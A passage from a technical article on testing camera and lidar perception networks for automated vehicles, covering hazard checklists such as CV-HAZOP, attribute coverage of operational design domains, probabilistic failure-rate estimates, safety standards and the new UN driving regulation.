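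They then combined every parameter with 17 guide words. Seven were standard HAZOP words, and the others described position and timing, such as "close" and "faster". For each of the 884 combinations, several experts independently wrote down what it could mean and how it could harm the result. Some combinations had no meaning and others had several, so the final list had 947 entries. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the work took nine experts a year. The table shows some of the results. Its entry on fog comes from a later version of the list in Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*.

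| Location and parameter | Guide word | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Medium, transparency | Less | Fog or haze reduces visibility with distance |
| Object, reflectance | As well as | A shiny patch on a dull surface causes glare |
| Objects, reflectance | Close | The algorithm takes a mirrored scene for a real one |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | The algorithm confuses identical objects in a regular row |
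| Camera optics, aperture | Where else | A reflection inside the lens looks like an object |
| Camera electronics, exposure | Less | Dark areas lose detail |

PAS 1883 includes fog and the height of the sun, but nothing like the last two rows. The guide words are useful because they prompt experts to consider things they might otherwise miss. For example, the researchers illustrate "temporal periodic" with a light that flickers 50 times a second. Anyone who applied that entry to traffic could have thought of flashing emergency lights ten years before Feldman and colleagues published their measurements. But this is a judgement in hindsight, and a list of more than 900 entries will contain something that resembles almost any failure.

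The method can also miss spurious correlations, because Zendel and colleagues define a hazard as anything that causes a loss of information on the way from the scene to the result. That definition covers blur, glare and hidden objects. But when a network labels part of an empty road as sidewalk because there are no cars on it, the image contains all the information the network needs. Experts could still list such a case under the algorithm, but tracing the path of light would not lead them to it.

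### Checking the list against images

Zendel and colleagues first tried the list on stereo vision, which calculates distances from small differences between two cameras' images. Six experts judged 289 of the 947 entries relevant to this task, rejected 552, and could not decide on 106 from the images alone. They then searched three public datasets for at least one example of each relevant hazard. They found 34 hazards in the 2006 edition of Middlebury, a collection of indoor scenes, and 57 in its 2014 edition. KITTI, a collection of street scenes, contained the most, but its 76 hazards were still only about a quarter of the relevant ones.

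To check whether the hazards increased errors, the experts outlined the affected areas, and the researchers compared six stereo algorithms' error rates there with their rates across the whole image. For every algorithm and dataset, the error rate in the outlined areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole image, and typically about 1.6 times. Boxes of the same size in random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the size of the areas does not explain the difference.

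This experiment shows that experts using the list can mark difficult areas, but not that they needed the list to do so. Anyone who works on stereo vision knows that a blank wall is difficult because it has nothing to match between the two images. A better test would have given a second group of experts a short list or no list, and compared the errors in the areas each group marked.

After finding that analysts interpreted the generic entries in considerably different ways, Zendel and colleagues rewrote them in their 2017 follow-up as 117 specific entries for stereo vision, such as "image has parts with clearly visible motion blur". They found usable examples of 48 in a larger group of datasets and no example of 50 others. The missing ones included dried mud that blurs part of the image, a cracked lens, one camera slightly out of focus, and strong noise in a well-lit scene. An algorithm could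 score highly on these datasets without encountering such faults. Images that contained hazards were more common among those that were difficult for the algorithms, including a neural network called MC-CNN.

The best evidence for driving comes from a dataset of street scenes. Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018), in *WildDash*, used a similar risk analysis to choose images and recorded which hazards each one contained. The WildDash benchmark website divides the images into groups with none, a little or a lot of each hazard, and calculates its effect from the network's score *s* in each group:

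$$\text{impact} = \frac{\min(s_{\text{low}},\, s_{\text{high}})}{\max(s_{\text{none}},\, s_{\text{low}})} - 1$$

The table gives the reported losses for three of the networks on the website, which label every pixel of a street scene.

| Hazard | Loss in score | Nearest attribute in PAS 1883 |
|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | 33% to 39% | None |
| Particles | 22% to 42% | Airborne particles, rain, snow |
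| Underexposure | 20% to 28% | Illumination, but not exposure |
| Overexposure | 7% to 15% | Illumination, but not exposure |

The taxonomy includes particles but omits windscreen problems, which apparently reduced the scores about as much. Of the results for these lists, this one comes closest to showing that a longer list identifies failures the shorter one misses.

However, the formula exaggerates small effects. The top of the fraction is never more than the score for images with a little of the hazard, and the bottom is never less than that score, so the result is never positive. If a harmless hazard scored 48, 52 and 50 in the three groups, the formula would give a loss of 4%. This alone is unlikely to produce losses of a third, but the images with windscreen problems may also show harder streets or come from worse cameras. The three networks were tested on the same images, so their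 agreement does not rule out these other causes.

The list has also helped in choosing training data. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) reports that adding images from a larger version of WildDash improved performance on visually difficult scenes. *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications* (Zendel, 2023) reports that the general checklist had grown to 1,470 entries.

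### Seven levels of detail and seven deficits

Padusinski and colleagues focus more on how objects relate to their surroundings. They argue that scenario-based tests mainly vary speeds and positions, but a network may fail because of a pattern on an object or the kind of place behind it. Their "granularity orders" describe a scene at seven levels, from an object's surface to the whole domain.

| Order | Level | Examples |
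|---|---|---|
| +3 | Domain | City |
| +2 | Scene | Downtown, suburb, city park |
| +1 | Object group | Vegetation |
| 0 | Single object | Car, building, traffic sign |
| −1 | Visible side | Front, back, side |
| −2 | Component | Hand |
| −3 | Surface element | Lettering, pattern, reflection |

A tester records a chain of descriptions through these levels, such as city, park, static objects, house, façade, wall and advertisement. The tester then notes whether the network recognised the object, misclassified it, missed it or detected something that was not there. Comparing chains can show, for example, that the network recognises a scooter downtown but not in a park.

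To decide what the levels had to cover, Padusinski and colleagues took seven disorders of human visual recognition from the psychology literature and looked for similar problems in neural networks. They illustrate the resulting "deficits" mostly with examples involving pedestrians.

| Deficit | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomplete domain knowledge | Fails to recognise people anywhere in a forest |
| Foreground against background | Recognises people in front of buildings but not in front of a park |
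| Foreground against foreground | Cannot separate one person from a crowd |
| Incomplete shape | Misses people shorter than 1.70 metres |
| Incomplete rotation | Recognises people from the front but not from the side |
| Missing link between part and whole | Detects an arm but not the person it belongs to |
| Faulty pattern association | Labels a print on a T-shirt as a traffic sign |

These categories fit several of the experiments on edited images better than CV-HAZOP does, especially those with unusual backgrounds. They cover the sensor less well. Noise can count as a faulty pattern, but none of the seven levels includes the windshield, the camera's angle or the strength of image compression.

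The researchers demonstrated the method on three scenarios and analysed them by hand. One tested whether a vehicle would react to a person crossing the road. The test failed repeatedly because the detector labelled a painted "30" speed-zone marking as a car, and the vehicle stopped for it. Without a record of this detail, a test team might have concluded that the vehicle handled the crossing badly. In another case, a network labelled both a stop-sign logo on a T-shirt and a protest placard as traffic signs.

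In the third case, the researchers seem to have used the descriptions to predict the failure. They noticed that SemanticKITTI, the Karlsruhe recordings used to train a lidar network, rarely showed open ground beside the road. They then recorded a road through a flat meadow in the same city, and the network labelled the road beyond five metres as vegetation. This is the right kind of test because the researchers identified the suspected weakness before recording new data. But they tested only one place, and a difference between the lidars could have contributed. The other two cases show that the levels can be used to describe a failure, which is much easier than predicting one.

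### Image quality in aviation

An ODD can also include image-level descriptors. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for aircraft, as part of work on a future aviation standard. It divides ODD parameters into three groups. Environmental parameters include the weather and, for optical sensors, brightness, contrast and blur. Operational parameters include altitude and speed, and system health parameters cover ageing and failed sensors.

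They also give the network its own ODD, which can be narrower than the aircraft's. In their example, a system supports take-offs from 1,300 feet below sea level up to 15,000 feet, but there is too little training data for airports below sea level, so the engineers restrict the network to altitudes at or above sea level. A carmaker could similarly allow the vehicle to drive in rain but use the camera network only while the image is sharp enough. Passengers and regulators would then not have to deal with limits on blur, which mean little to anyone who doesn't work with cameras.

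Kaakai and colleagues use the term "novelty" for data that lie inside the ODD as written but would lie outside it if the description weren't missing a parameter. Suppose an ODD for take-off specifies altitude and Mach number (speed relative to the speed of sound) but not air temperature. The speed of sound depends on air temperature, so the same altitude and Mach number can describe different situations on a hot and a cold day. A network trained only in cold conditions may respond wrongly in hot ones, even though the ODD permits both values.

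They warn that a monitor may be unable to detect such data in operation, because if it could, engineers would already have included the relevant parameter. This is too pessimistic in some cases, including their own example, since aircraft routinely measure air temperature. Engineers can omit a parameter because they didn't think it mattered, then easily add it when they learn that it does. The warning is more convincing for parameters that no sensor measures.

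Kaakai and colleagues validated their approach through agreement among industry experts and did not test whether image-quality parameters predict errors. In the landing experiment by Dario and colleagues, a monitor of such image properties barely beat random rejection on ordinary pictures, which suggests that these parameters may predict errors poorly. Better measures of image quality might predict errors more reliably, especially if engineers chose them by comparing them with a network's errors, as Wolf and colleagues did for windshields.

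### Counting the combinations for one pedestrian

Suppose a camera records a child running out from behind a parked van on a wet residential street at dusk. The table describes the frame with five scene-level, seven object-level and five image-level attributes. The number after each attribute is how many values it can have.

| Level | Attributes and number of values | This frame | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
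| Scene | Road type 4, surface 3, rainfall 6, illumination 3, traffic 3 | Residential, wet, light rain, dusk, light traffic | 648 |
| Object | Height 3, posture 4, visible side 4, clothing 3, share visible 4, distance 5, background 4 | Short, running, left side, dark, half visible, 20 to 30 metres, brick wall | 11,520 |
| Image | Blur 3, contrast 3, exposure 3, drops on the glass 3, compression 2 | Slight blur, low contrast, normal exposure, a few drops, weak compression | 162 |

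With only the scene-level attributes, a developer could plausibly record every combination. Adding the object-level attributes raises the number of combinations to about 7.5 million, and adding the image-level attributes raises it to 1.2 billion. Recording one frame of each at ten frames a second would take almost four years, even if no combination repeated.

One frame per combination is also too few to estimate an error rate. A tester needs about 300 independent frames without an error to show with 95% confidence that the rate for one combination is below 1%, which comes to about 360 billion frames for the whole list. A second pedestrian in the image would multiply the number of combinations by another 11,520.

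Rules about which values can occur together would reduce the number of combinations. An ontology, which describes these relations as well as the attributes themselves, could exclude a dry road in heavy rain, for example. But even if such rules removed nine out of ten combinations, about 120 million would remain.

Testers can instead cover pairs of values. The 17 attributes have 1,687 such pairs, and a few dozen well-chosen frames could contain all of them. Those frames would include a dark coat with low contrast and a running child at dusk, but not necessarily a short, half-hidden child in dark clothes at dusk with drops on the glass. Some failures need several conditions at once, as Waymo's collision with the utility pole did.

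Zendel and colleagues look for one image for each entry, preferably with no other hazard in it. Testing every combination would be impossible, because 117 stereo entries that can each be present or absent give about 1.7 × 10³⁵ combinations. They acknowledge that one image per hazard is too few for reliable statistics, and recommend series of images in which each hazard gradually gets worse, to find the point where an algorithm fails.

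### Labels, and what a vehicle can measure

Data must be labelled for each added attribute before anyone can sort by it. At three seconds per label, labelling 100,000 pedestrians for the 12 object-level and image-level attributes above would take a person 1,000 hours. Padusinski and colleagues concede that manual labelling is unrealistic for the terabytes or petabytes that test vehicles record. Automatic labelling takes much less work, but vision-language models' errors on such attributes can hide or exaggerate weaknesses.

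Difficult conditions can also make the labels less reliable. One of the engineers interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues suspected that annotators mark people less accurately on rainy nights than by day. In the KITTI images that Zendel and colleagues tested in 2015, the laser scanner measured reference distances for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those in hazardous areas, because reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb laser scanners as well as cameras. A hazard can therefore look less harmful than it is, because reference distances are missing where it does the most damage.

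A vehicle could use some of the new descriptors to monitor its ODD while driving. It can estimate blur, contrast and exposure from the image, and it may be able to detect drops on the glass. But it can measure object-level descriptors, such as how dark a pedestrian's coat is or how much of the pedestrian is visible, only after it has detected the pedestrian. If the network misses the child behind the van, the vehicle has no clothing to measure, so an ODD limit on dark clothing would fail when it was needed. Another sensor, such as a lidar, might still detect the child, but then the vehicle should brake whatever the child is wearing.

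Object-level attributes therefore belong mainly in test plans and data collection, where people or another system has already found the pedestrians. Excluding children in dark coats from an ODD would also be useless, because a developer cannot keep them off the street.

### Drawing the domain from recorded data

Another way to deal with the number of combinations is to derive the ODD from recorded operation instead of writing it in advance. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, treat each recorded condition as a point whose coordinates are parameters such as speed and altitude. Each recorded point *i* gives a new condition *x* an affinity αᵢ(*x*) between 0 and 1, which falls as the distance between them grows. The method combines these values as

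$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \big(1 - \alpha_i(x)\big)$$

and places the new condition inside the ODD if the result reaches a threshold. If two recorded points each give it 0.6, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.84.

The derived ODD handles relations between parameters better than a list of separate ranges. If a vehicle has driven fast on dry roads and slowly on icy ones, separate ranges for speed and surface would also permit driving fast on ice, but the derived ODD would not. In a test with data for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, the researchers left out a region of conditions. The convex hull of the remaining points, which is the smallest shape without dents that encloses them, wrongly included 55% of the test points from that region, compared with 4% for the researchers' method.

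The method also rejects many valid conditions. In the main tests, at the chosen threshold, it accepted only 59% of the valid test conditions for vertical avoidance and 46% for horizontal avoidance, because the recorded flights had covered little of the permitted space. With more parameters, the same recordings would cover a smaller share of the space.

The coordinates are still parameters that someone chose and named. If they are rainfall, illumination and road type, a child in a dark coat and an adult in a yellow one can fall on the same point, and more data will not separate them. Christensen and colleagues also state that their ODD shows where data are dense, which does not mean that operation there is safe. A condition that is common in the recordings will lie well inside the ODD even if the network handles it badly.

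Feature-based detectors for unfamiliar inputs use the network's own internal values as coordinates, which removes the need for named attributes. The researchers deliberately excluded learned detectors of this kind because each would need its own training and safety assurance, and therefore another ODD.

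## What attribute coverage can and cannot support in a safety claim

A developer has to persuade a regulator, an insurer or its own management that it has tested enough. One common argument is a coverage claim, a statement that the training or test data include the attribute values, or combinations of values, that the ODD allows. This is fairly easy to check, but it is evidence of safety only under an assumption about the frames that share a combination.

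### Four ways to count

Suppose an ODD has three attributes: illumination (day, dusk or night), rainfall (none, light or heavy) and road type (motorway or residential). Together they have 8 values, 21 pairs of values and 18 full combinations. A developer tests a network on three frames, which show a dry motorway by day, a residential street in light rain at dusk, and a motorway in heavy rain at night. The vehicle will spend 45%, 2% and 1% of its driving time in these combinations. The developer could report any of four figures.

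| Measure | Calculation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Each value | 8 of 8 | 100% |
| Each pair of values | 9 of 21 | 43% |
| Each full combination | 3 of 18 | 17% |
| Weighted by exposure | 45% + 2% + 1% | 48% |

Nine well-chosen frames would raise pair coverage to 100% and still leave out half of the combinations. The weighted measure adds up how often each tested combination occurs in use. If *T* is the set of tested combinations, it is

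$$C = \sum_{a \in T} P(a)$$

This measure encourages developers to test common conditions first. A combination that makes up 0.01% of driving hardly affects it, however dangerous that combination is.

None of the four figures includes the network's results, so a network that failed on all three frames would have the same coverage as one that passed.

Researchers have proposed more detailed measures. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp, 2024) proposes metrics for checking whether scenarios collected from driving data cover all relevant aspects of an ODD. *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs* (Rabe) proposes three properties for a dataset: every scenario in the ODD has some data, each has at least a minimum amount, and the amounts represent the ODD without bias. All of these measures require someone to decide first which aspects are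 relevant.

### The hidden premise

The usual argument from coverage to safety is that if the tests include every combination of attributes the ODD permits, and the network meets its requirement in those tests, then it will meet the requirement throughout the ODD. Balcombe's slides, *Certification of AVs* (2020), include a stronger version, in which sufficient coverage of known scenarios justifies expecting the system to react effectively in unknown ones too.

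The conclusion follows only if the error rate is roughly uniform within each combination of attributes, so that the tested frames represent the untested ones. This is the practical form of attribute sufficiency, the condition that frames with the same labels have the same error probability wherever the vehicle drives.

Software testers have long relied on a similar premise, the uniformity hypothesis. They divide possible inputs into classes and assume that any two inputs from one class are equally good at revealing a given error. Conventional software often gives them a clear reason to assume this. If a program brakes whenever the speed exceeds 60 km/h, it runs the same line of code at 70 and at 80, so one test is good evidence about both. A perception network has no line of code for rain at night, so success on one rainy night frame is much weaker evidence about another.

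In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) adapts the hypothesis to machine learning, arguing that testers should keep subdividing the ODD until the failure rate is likely to be equal across samples from the same class. He concedes that they can hardly do this systematically with realistic resources, and advises them to make the classes as fine as they can.

A developer doesn't need the premise if the test frames are a random sample of the driving the vehicle will do. The error rate on those frames is then a valid estimate of the average error rate in that driving, however unevenly the errors are spread. But a test set built to cover attributes is rarely random in this way, and the driving may change after release.

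### One combination, two districts

Consider a single combination, such as a residential street in light rain at dusk. In 99.9% of its frames nothing unusual is present, and the network fails on 1 in 10,000. The other 0.1% contain an unlisted factor, and the network fails on half of those. The overall failure rate is

$$0.999 \times 0.0001 + 0.001 \times 0.5 \approx 0.0006$$

or about 6 in 10,000. The vehicle then starts work in a second district, where the factor appears in 1% of frames.

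| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with the factor | 0.1% | 1% |
| Failures without the factor, per 10,000 frames | 1 | 1 |
| Failures with the factor, per 10,000 frames | 5 | 50 |
| Total failures, per 10,000 frames | 6 | 51 |
| Share of failures that involve the factor | 83% | 98% |
| Coverage of this combination | 100% | 100% |

Failures become about 8.5 times as frequent while coverage stays at 100%.

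The developer may have had no warning. A random sample of 1,000 frames from the first district contains no frame with the factor with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.37, and no failure of any kind with probability 0.55. Seeing 1,000 frames without a failure would justify claiming only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 1,000. That claim is true in the first district but false in the second, where the rate is 5.1 in 1,000 even though the ODD labels are identical.

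These probabilities assume that the 1,000 frames are independent. If they came from ten drives of 100 frames each, and the factor was either present for a whole drive or absent, the chance of missing it would be 0.999¹⁰, or 99%. A smeared lens or a warped windshield, for example, would typically last a whole drive. The chance of detecting such factors therefore depends more on the number of separate drives, vehicles and places than on the number of frames.

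Adding the factor to the attribute list would solve the problem in this example by splitting the combination into two parts with stable error rates, but the developer would first have to know about the factor.

### Causes that rarely repeat

If most failures come from a very large number of rare causes, a pattern known as a heavy tail, developers may not be able to discover the important factors by driving enough and repairing whatever fails. Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and a principal author of the safety standard UL 4600, has made this argument.

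Two imaginary vehicles each fail once per 100,000 kilometres on average. The first has ten causes of failure, each occurring once per million kilometres, while the second has 10,000 causes, each occurring once per billion kilometres. The developer drives each vehicle for 10 million kilometres and permanently repairs every cause the first time it appears.

| | Ten common causes | 10,000 rare causes |
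|---|---|---|
| Failure rate at the start | 1 per 100,000 km | 1 per 100,000 km |
| Chance that a given cause appears | More than 99.99% | About 1% |
| Causes repaired | Almost certainly all ten | About 100 |
| Remaining failure rate | Close to zero | About 99% of the original |

The second developer has fixed about ten times as many problems as the first, but its vehicle is about as dangerous as before. That would still be true if it turned each problem into a new attribute and so added 100 attributes.

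Koopman's argument is convincing about what could happen but doesn't establish which vehicle resembles a real one. The evidence is mixed. In searches of pedestrian data, many of a detector's errors fell into groups with simple names, which suggests some common causes. The recall filings describe configurations as specific as a pickup towed backwards at an angle, which look more like the heavy tail. A real vehicle may well have both, in which case longer attribute lists will help at first, then less and less.

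Koopman does not reject lists either. In *A Systematic Methodology for Specifying the Operational Design Domain of Automated Vehicles*, Eichenseer, Sarkar and Shakeri credit him and a co-author, Fratrik, with a comprehensive list of factors for describing where a vehicle operates. The heavy tail is a reason to doubt that covering any such list is enough.

### Adding probabilities to the ODD

Wiesbrock, of the Berlin company ITPower Solutions, argues that test results for a neural network are meaningful only as statistics, and that a list of conditions therefore needs probabilities.

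Wiesbrock's simplest example is a network that correctly recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 pictures of cats and 100 of dogs, and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another reverses the numbers and measures 86%. Both tests cover cats and dogs completely. In Germany, where he puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about three to four, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Combinatorial testing, which selects frames to cover pairs or larger groups of values, has the same problem because it gives rare and common conditions similar weight. It is still good for finding faults, but the failure rate it measures doesn't predict the rate on the road.

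Wiesbrock's model starts with an ontology of the ODD and assigns a probability to each class of situation. A large ODD has too many combinations for anyone to write down the probability of each, so modellers specify how common each value is on its own and describe the dependencies with simple functions, such as one that reduces the number of pedestrians on rainy days. Software then calculates the joint probabilities. Wiesbrock demonstrates the method on automatic trains, where the area around the track is easier to describe than a city street.

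The model tells testers which conditions to sample and how many test cases they need. Suppose the permitted failure rate is *p*₀ and the developer expects the true rate, *p*, to be half of that. One of Wiesbrock's formulas for the number of cases is

$$n \ge \left(\frac{z_\alpha\,\sigma + z_\beta\,\sigma_0}{p_0 - p}\right)^2$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of a single pass-or-fail result at the expected rate, √(*p*(1 − *p*)), and σ₀ is the same quantity at the permitted rate. α is the accepted risk of rejecting a good network, β is the accepted risk of accepting a bad one, and the *z* values come from the normal distribution. If both risks are 5%, both *z* values are 1.645. A permitted rate of 1 in 1,000 then requires about 31,500 random test cases, and a rate of 1 in a million requires about 31.5 million.

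Developers can also use the probabilities to correct failure rates from old tests. Suppose a test set has 90,000 daytime frames with 45 failures and 10,000 night frames with 30. The raw failure rate is 0.075%. If the vehicle will do 40% of its driving at night, the corrected rate is 0.6 × 0.05% + 0.4 × 0.3%, or 0.15%, twice the raw rate. The correction makes the estimate less certain, because most of it depends on the 30 night failures.

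An average miss rate can hide a group that the network misses much more often than others. In another of Wiesbrock's hypothetical cases, a system misses people with light skin once in 10 billion cases and people with dark skin once in 50 million. With equal numbers of both, it would miss about one person in 100 million, which roughly meets the requirement. Wiesbrock therefore wants developers to meet the requirement separately for each group. This is a good rule, but developers can apply it only to groups they have named.

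In the example with two districts, Wiesbrock's method would record the combination's failure rate as 6 in 10,000 and apply it to the second district, where the true rate is 51 in 10,000. Modelling how often it rains at dusk does not correct for how often an unlisted factor occurs. Wiesbrock reports that even rough probabilities gave much better results than combinatorial tests in his experiments, which is plausible for the conditions in the model.

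Aviation engineers reach a similar position from the opposite direction, starting with the permitted risk. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a network's failure probability by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs on which it is wrong:

$$P(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x} e(x)\,P(x)$$

*e*(*x*) is 1 if the network fails on input *x* and 0 otherwise. The formula has no term for coverage. A developer has to know how likely each kind of input is, and Pai calls a careful description of those probabilities a key requirement when defining an ODD.

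His example is a camera system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "no entry" sign at an airport. After accounting for the number of signs on an average flight, the safety analysis allows the perception component to miss 2 signs in 10,000. The system has 12 images in which to find each sign. If a single detection were enough and the misses were independent, the network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the target, because 0.49¹² is about 0.0002. But a film of dirt could hide the sign in all 12 images. If that happened at more than one sign in 5,000, the system would fail to meet the target however well the network did otherwise.

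### What standards require

The main safety standards already call for more than coverage. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. In *Resolving Confusion of Unknowns in Autonomous Vehicles*, Madala and Do describe the aim of the standard's 2019 edition as enlarging the set of known, harmless scenarios and shrinking the sets of known and unknown hazardous ones. Tests organised by attribute deal mainly with known hazards. An unsuspected windshield flaw is an unknown hazard, and coverage figures don't measure how many unknown hazards remain.

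Madala and Do also distinguish between scenarios unknown to the engineers, to the vehicle and to the network. A network may correctly detect a strange vehicle that no engineer had considered, because it resembles vehicles in the training data. The network may also miss a pedestrian it detected in the previous frame, even though the engineers planned for pedestrians. A finished list of attributes records what the engineers know, which is only a rough guide to what the network has learned.

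UL 4600 sets out how to build a safety case for an autonomous vehicle. According to Madala and Do, it recommends feedback loops in which developers track newly discovered unknowns and change the design. They note that nobody can identify every unknown, so both standards focus on showing that unknowns are rare and on learning from those that occur.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It defines a life cycle for datasets, in which developers set requirements for properties such as completeness, analyse how shortcomings in the data could affect safety, and check the data against the requirements. Rabe's statement that current standards set no requirements for systems based on machine learning is therefore out of date. But developers can judge completeness only against a description of what the dataset should contain, so if the description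 omits something, the data may omit it too without anyone noticing.

### What regulators require

The European Commission's rules for fully automated vehicles rely heavily on scenarios. They set parameters for traffic scenarios and criteria for judging whether a manufacturer's safety concept addresses those scenarios and their hazards. Manufacturers must also report data from vehicles in use. A March 2026 amendment adds validation through selected scenarios for automated parking systems, which the Commission now allows in unlimited numbers. Guidance from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, also covers safety thresholds and how to demonstrate that a vehicle meets them, since a scenario catalogue alone can't demonstrate this.

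The new United Nations rules discuss coverage more explicitly. The responsible UN forum voted for them on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Under a United Nations notice (2026) dated 30 July, countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185, which will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the EU is expected to add it to its own approval rules soon after adoption.

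Foretellix's *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage* quotes the main provisions. Manufacturers must explain how they choose scenarios "to provide reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", and give the method, metrics and targets they used to decide what coverage is reasonable. Assessors then judge the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests. A safety case counts as robust only if the tests reasonably cover foreseeable conditions and events in the intended area of operation.

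Foretellix sells software for measuring coverage, so it has an interest in presenting this requirement as the main one. It says that miles driven are not evidence under the regulation, but none of the provisions it quotes contains that rule, and road tests are one of the three kinds of test that assessors consider. The quoted provisions also set no minimum percentage. Manufacturers choose their own metric and target, so one could report the 100% from the three-frame example and another the 17%. The assessor would have to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

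Whether a condition is foreseeable matters more to a safety claim than any coverage percentage. Flashing emergency lights are foreseeable even if an ODD doesn't list them, because any driver has seen them and researchers have measured their effect on detectors. An assessor could therefore ask for evidence about them. An unusual combination of lens and windshield would be harder to call foreseeable, at least until someone publishes a failure involving it.

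Draft guidance on the UN rules supports this broad reading. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a European Commission proposal to judge coverage by the operating environment, the vehicle's driving skills, types of scenario, and compliance with traffic rules. According to a footnote, none of these alone can robustly document coverage. Under another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, assessors could request tests of situations missing from a manufacturer's evidence and vary the environmental assumptions in tests the manufacturer had already run. Assessors could then test a factor that the manufacturer had left out.

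A revised Commission proposal on tests of the fall-back response, which brings the vehicle to safety when it can't continue, no longer mentions statistical methods for choosing a sample size. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the guidance was still under revision in September 2026, so these details may change.

The UN rules depend on more than coverage. A session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes them as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring after release than on tests with fixed pass marks. According to the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the monitoring duty in the companion technical regulation requires manufacturers to investigate safety-relevant occurrences, report them to the authorities and use what they learn to refine their list of hazards.

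### The case for counting attributes

Coverage is much better at revealing missing tests than at proving safety. If a developer has no frames of heavy rain at night, its tests provide no direct evidence about those conditions, and a simple table will quickly show the gap. Even a thousand such frames would justify only a modest conclusion. Developers should therefore stop if coverage is low and go on to harder questions only once it is high.

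Named attributes also make a safety argument traceable. Rabe's method translates an ODD into scenarios and links each scenario to the frames that show it. An engineer can look up the data supporting "motorway at night", or the requirement that a given frame supports. When the ODD grows to include snow, the engineer can use the links to find which data are missing.

The same method carries a risk because Rabe also proposes saving computation by deleting data that the ODD does not require. Suppose a combination of attributes has 100,000 frames, of which 100 contain an unlisted factor. Reducing it to 1,000 randomly chosen frames leaves about one frame with the factor on average, and none with probability 0.37. Attribute coverage stays at 100%, but most or all of the frames that might have taught the network about the factor are gone. Rabe says the reduction preserves performance but lists the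 measurements on driving datasets as future work. A developer should measure the effect on unusual frames before deleting data.

Attributes work particularly well where physics limits a sensor. Eichenseer and colleagues read a UN rule for automated lane keeping as requiring a vehicle travelling at 130 km/h to detect objects at least 150 metres ahead. In the CARLA simulator, their camera's range was 204.8 metres by day and 135.0 metres at night, so they excluded night driving at 130 km/h from the ODD. Adding a lidar raised the night range to 193.4 metres, which would meet the requirement. These are simulated ranges for one scene, but the reasoning is sound, and it uses only the attribute "time of day".

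Finally, attributes help assign responsibility. If an ODD permits light rain and a shuttle misses a pedestrian in light rain, the developer can't blame the weather. If an operator sends the same shuttle out in a snowstorm, the operator has broken a clearly stated limit. A description based on a network's internal numbers might predict errors better, but an operator could not follow it and a court would struggle to apply it.

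### Random samples from real driving

A random sample of frames from vehicles in use contains unlisted factors about as often as the vehicles meet them, so the developer doesn't have to name the factors first. If a factor appears in 0.1% of frames, about 3,000 independent frames give a 95% chance of including it at least once, and about 6,000 give the same chance of including at least one failure that involves it.

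The choice of frames to sample must not depend on what the network detected. A company that saves only the moments when its software braked hard or reported uncertainty will collect little footage of the pedestrians the network confidently missed. People, or a much more accurate offline system, also have to label everything in the sampled frames, because the network's output doesn't include the objects it missed.

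The developer can use such samples to test the uniformity premise directly. With 10,000 frames from each of the two districts in the earlier example, the developer would expect about 6 failures in one and 51 in the other. The districts have the same attribute labels, so a difference that large would be strong evidence of an unlisted factor. The developer could then look through the 51 failures for what they have in common.

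The resulting claim is narrower than "the vehicle is safe in its ODD". For example, a developer might state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000 for driving like that of a named fleet in named cities over a given six months. A new city, windshield supplier or software version would require a new sample.

### Incidents after release

Monitoring after release adds evidence about events too rare for a sample of frames to capture. It can reveal a cause that no test plan included, as the recalls did with the towed pickup. To calculate a rate, the developer also has to record how far the fleet drove and how often it met the relevant condition.

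Showing that a rare kind of crash is rare enough takes a lot of driving. A fleet that has driven *N* kilometres without such a crash can claim with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*N* per kilometre. To support a rate below one per 100 million kilometres, it would have to drive about 300 million kilometres without one. A major software update partway through would weaken the claim, because some of the distance would have been driven with the earlier software.

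Developers can learn faster from smaller events than from crashes because smaller events, such as late braking or a pedestrian whom the lidar detected and the camera missed, happen more often. Their number reliably indicates crash risk only if they have the same causes as crashes. On-board monitors that flag unfamiliar inputs can also help select recordings for review, where a false alarm takes a few minutes of someone's time, whereas a false alarm during driving could stop a car on a motorway.

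### Independent sensors

A second sensor can protect a vehicle from a factor that nobody has named. If a camera and a lidar each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian one time in a million.

A shared cause can destroy most of that benefit. Suppose 0.1% of pedestrians appear in a condition, such as dense spray from a truck, in which each sensor misses half of them. Each sensor misses 1 in 2,000 of the others, so its total miss rate is still about 1 in 1,000. The chance that both miss the same pedestrian is then about

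$$0.001 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.00025$$

or 1 in 4,000, which is 250 times the figure for independent sensors. A safety case should therefore report how often the sensors fail on the same pedestrian. Multiplying their separate miss rates can be badly misleading.

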